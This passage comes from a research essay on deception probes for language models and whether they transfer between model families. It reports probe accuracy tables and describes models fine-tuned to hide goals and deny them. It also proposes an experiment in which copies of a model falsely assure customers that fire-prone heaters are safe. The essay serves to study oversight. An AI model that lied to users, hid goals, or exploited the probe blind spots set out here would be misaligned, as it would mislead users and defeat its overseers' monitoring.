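| Kind of lie | One fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind |
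|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.14 means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies in 86% of pairs, perhaps because a denial of hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary, honest refusal. A perfect map would reproduce this reversal in the target model.

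Newer probes do better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which AI agents may sabotage a task. Nearly every probe improved with model size in both the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, and most scored above 0.90 on the largest models. This helps monitoring but weakens the case for transfer. If larger models are easier to probe, a developer may do better by using the same method to train a probe on the new model than by transferring one from a smaller, older model.

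*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 anchor prompts to transfer deception probes between small models from the Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2 families. AUROC averaged 0.933 when both models lied in the same role-playing format, and 0.821 when the probe was trained on role-play and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse. However, the prompts instructed the models to lie, so a probe could succeed by detecting those instructions, much as probes in Kim and Han's anchor space could detect datasets. The lying prompts were also longer. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma suspects that the padding itself disturbs Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

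### Borrowing a probe from a deliberately deceptive model

Researchers lack trustworthy labels for deception, but they could train a source model to deceive in known situations and train a probe on it. They could then use a map fitted on ordinary text to transfer the probe to a new model whose honesty is unknown.

The first difficulty is that ordinary text may never put the target into a deceptive state. Rearranging the earlier formula for a ridge map's transferred weights gives

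Gᵀw = T(TᵀT + αI)⁻¹(Sᵀw)

The transferred probe is therefore a weighted sum of the target's centred activations on the fitting texts. If the target has a direction for its own deception and no fitting text moves its activations along that direction, the probe gives that direction a weight of exactly zero. When the target lies, its activations could then move far along that direction without changing the probe's score.

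Lee and Kondor showed how much the text used to fit the map matters, even for an easy concept and two models from the same family. When they fitted the map between Qwen2.5 7B and 3B on film reviews alone, sentiment transferred with an AUROC of 0.966, but toxicity reached only 0.596 and jailbreaking 0.523. Using unlabelled safety text raised toxicity to 0.902 and jailbreaking to 0.941. This may not work for deception, because a model that reads about a lie isn't lying. The map might match how the two models represent lying as a topic but leave out whatever each does when it lies.

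The target model may also encode deception differently from the source model, or not at all. Training a model to deceive could create a direction that exists only in that model. Results from Anthropic's defection probes are consistent with this concern, since their directions transferred only between backdoored models with the same base. A transferred probe would still produce a score for such a target, so a low score could mean either that the target was honest or that the probe couldn't detect its deception.

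A more promising version plants the deception in a copy of the target. The copy shares almost all of its coordinates with the original, so a probe trained on it may work on the original without a map. *Telling FIBS* used models of this kind. Researchers had fine-tuned each one to pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. One steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaved normally with other users. The experimenters then asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have. A developer could do the same with the new model, and would need a map only if fine-tuning were impossible or too expensive. Planted deception might not resemble deception that arises on its own, and using a probe from another model doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

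### A test that separates a state from a topic

A decisive test has to keep the text fixed while the model's state changes. Nyoma took a step towards this by training two GPT-2 models that gave the same false answers. In this training, one learned the correct answers but gave false ones when a trigger appeared, while the other, a "naive liar", learned only the false answers. However, Nyoma used this control to test a different measure of deception, not probes transferred between model families. The two models were also trained separately, so a detector could tell them apart through some unrelated effect of training.

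Swapping the lies between two copies would remove that problem. Suppose researchers invent 200 electric heaters and divide them at random into groups X and Y.

1. Fine-tune one copy of the target on documents reporting that the heaters in group X catch fire and those in group Y are safe. Fine-tune a second copy on the same documents with the groups swapped.
2. Train both copies to assure customers, in identical words, that every heater is safe. Use other invented heaters for this training, so that the copies don't simply memorise the answers.
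3. Check that each copy still knows which heaters are dangerous, for example by asking it to advise a repair engineer.
4. Train a deception probe on the source model using planted lies about an unrelated subject, and move it through a map fitted on text that mentions none of the heaters.
5. Run the same 200 customer conversations through both copies. In each copy, compute the AUROC for ranking assurances about dangerous heaters above assurances about safe ones, then average the two AUROCs.

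When the conversation is about a heater in group X, the first copy is lying and the second is sincere, although the words are the same. A detector that responds only to the text gives each conversation the same score in both copies. If its AUROC is 0.7 in the first copy, it must be 0.3 in the second, so the average is exactly 0.5. The old model reading the conversations would also get 0.5. A general shift caused by fine-tuning wouldn't help either, because it shifts all the scores within a copy equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

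With 100 heaters in each group, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03, so a result of 0.60 would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers should still repeat the test with several pairs of copies, since fine-tuning runs differ.

A probe might pass by detecting the model's memory of a fire risk rather than the lie. To check, the researchers can ask both copies what colour each heater is. The copies still have the memory, but the colour question gives them nothing to lie about, so a deception probe should no longer separate the groups. If the probe separates them as well as before, it has detected the memory rather than the deception.

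The test also needs a native probe, trained on half of the heaters in both copies and tested on the rest. If that probe scores about 0.5 too, the lie isn't linearly readable at the chosen layer, and the test can't show whether the map works. If the native probe scores 0.90 and the transferred one 0.50, the map has transferred a topic at most. If both score well, the researchers can set each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of the copies' sincere answers, then count how many lies it catches.
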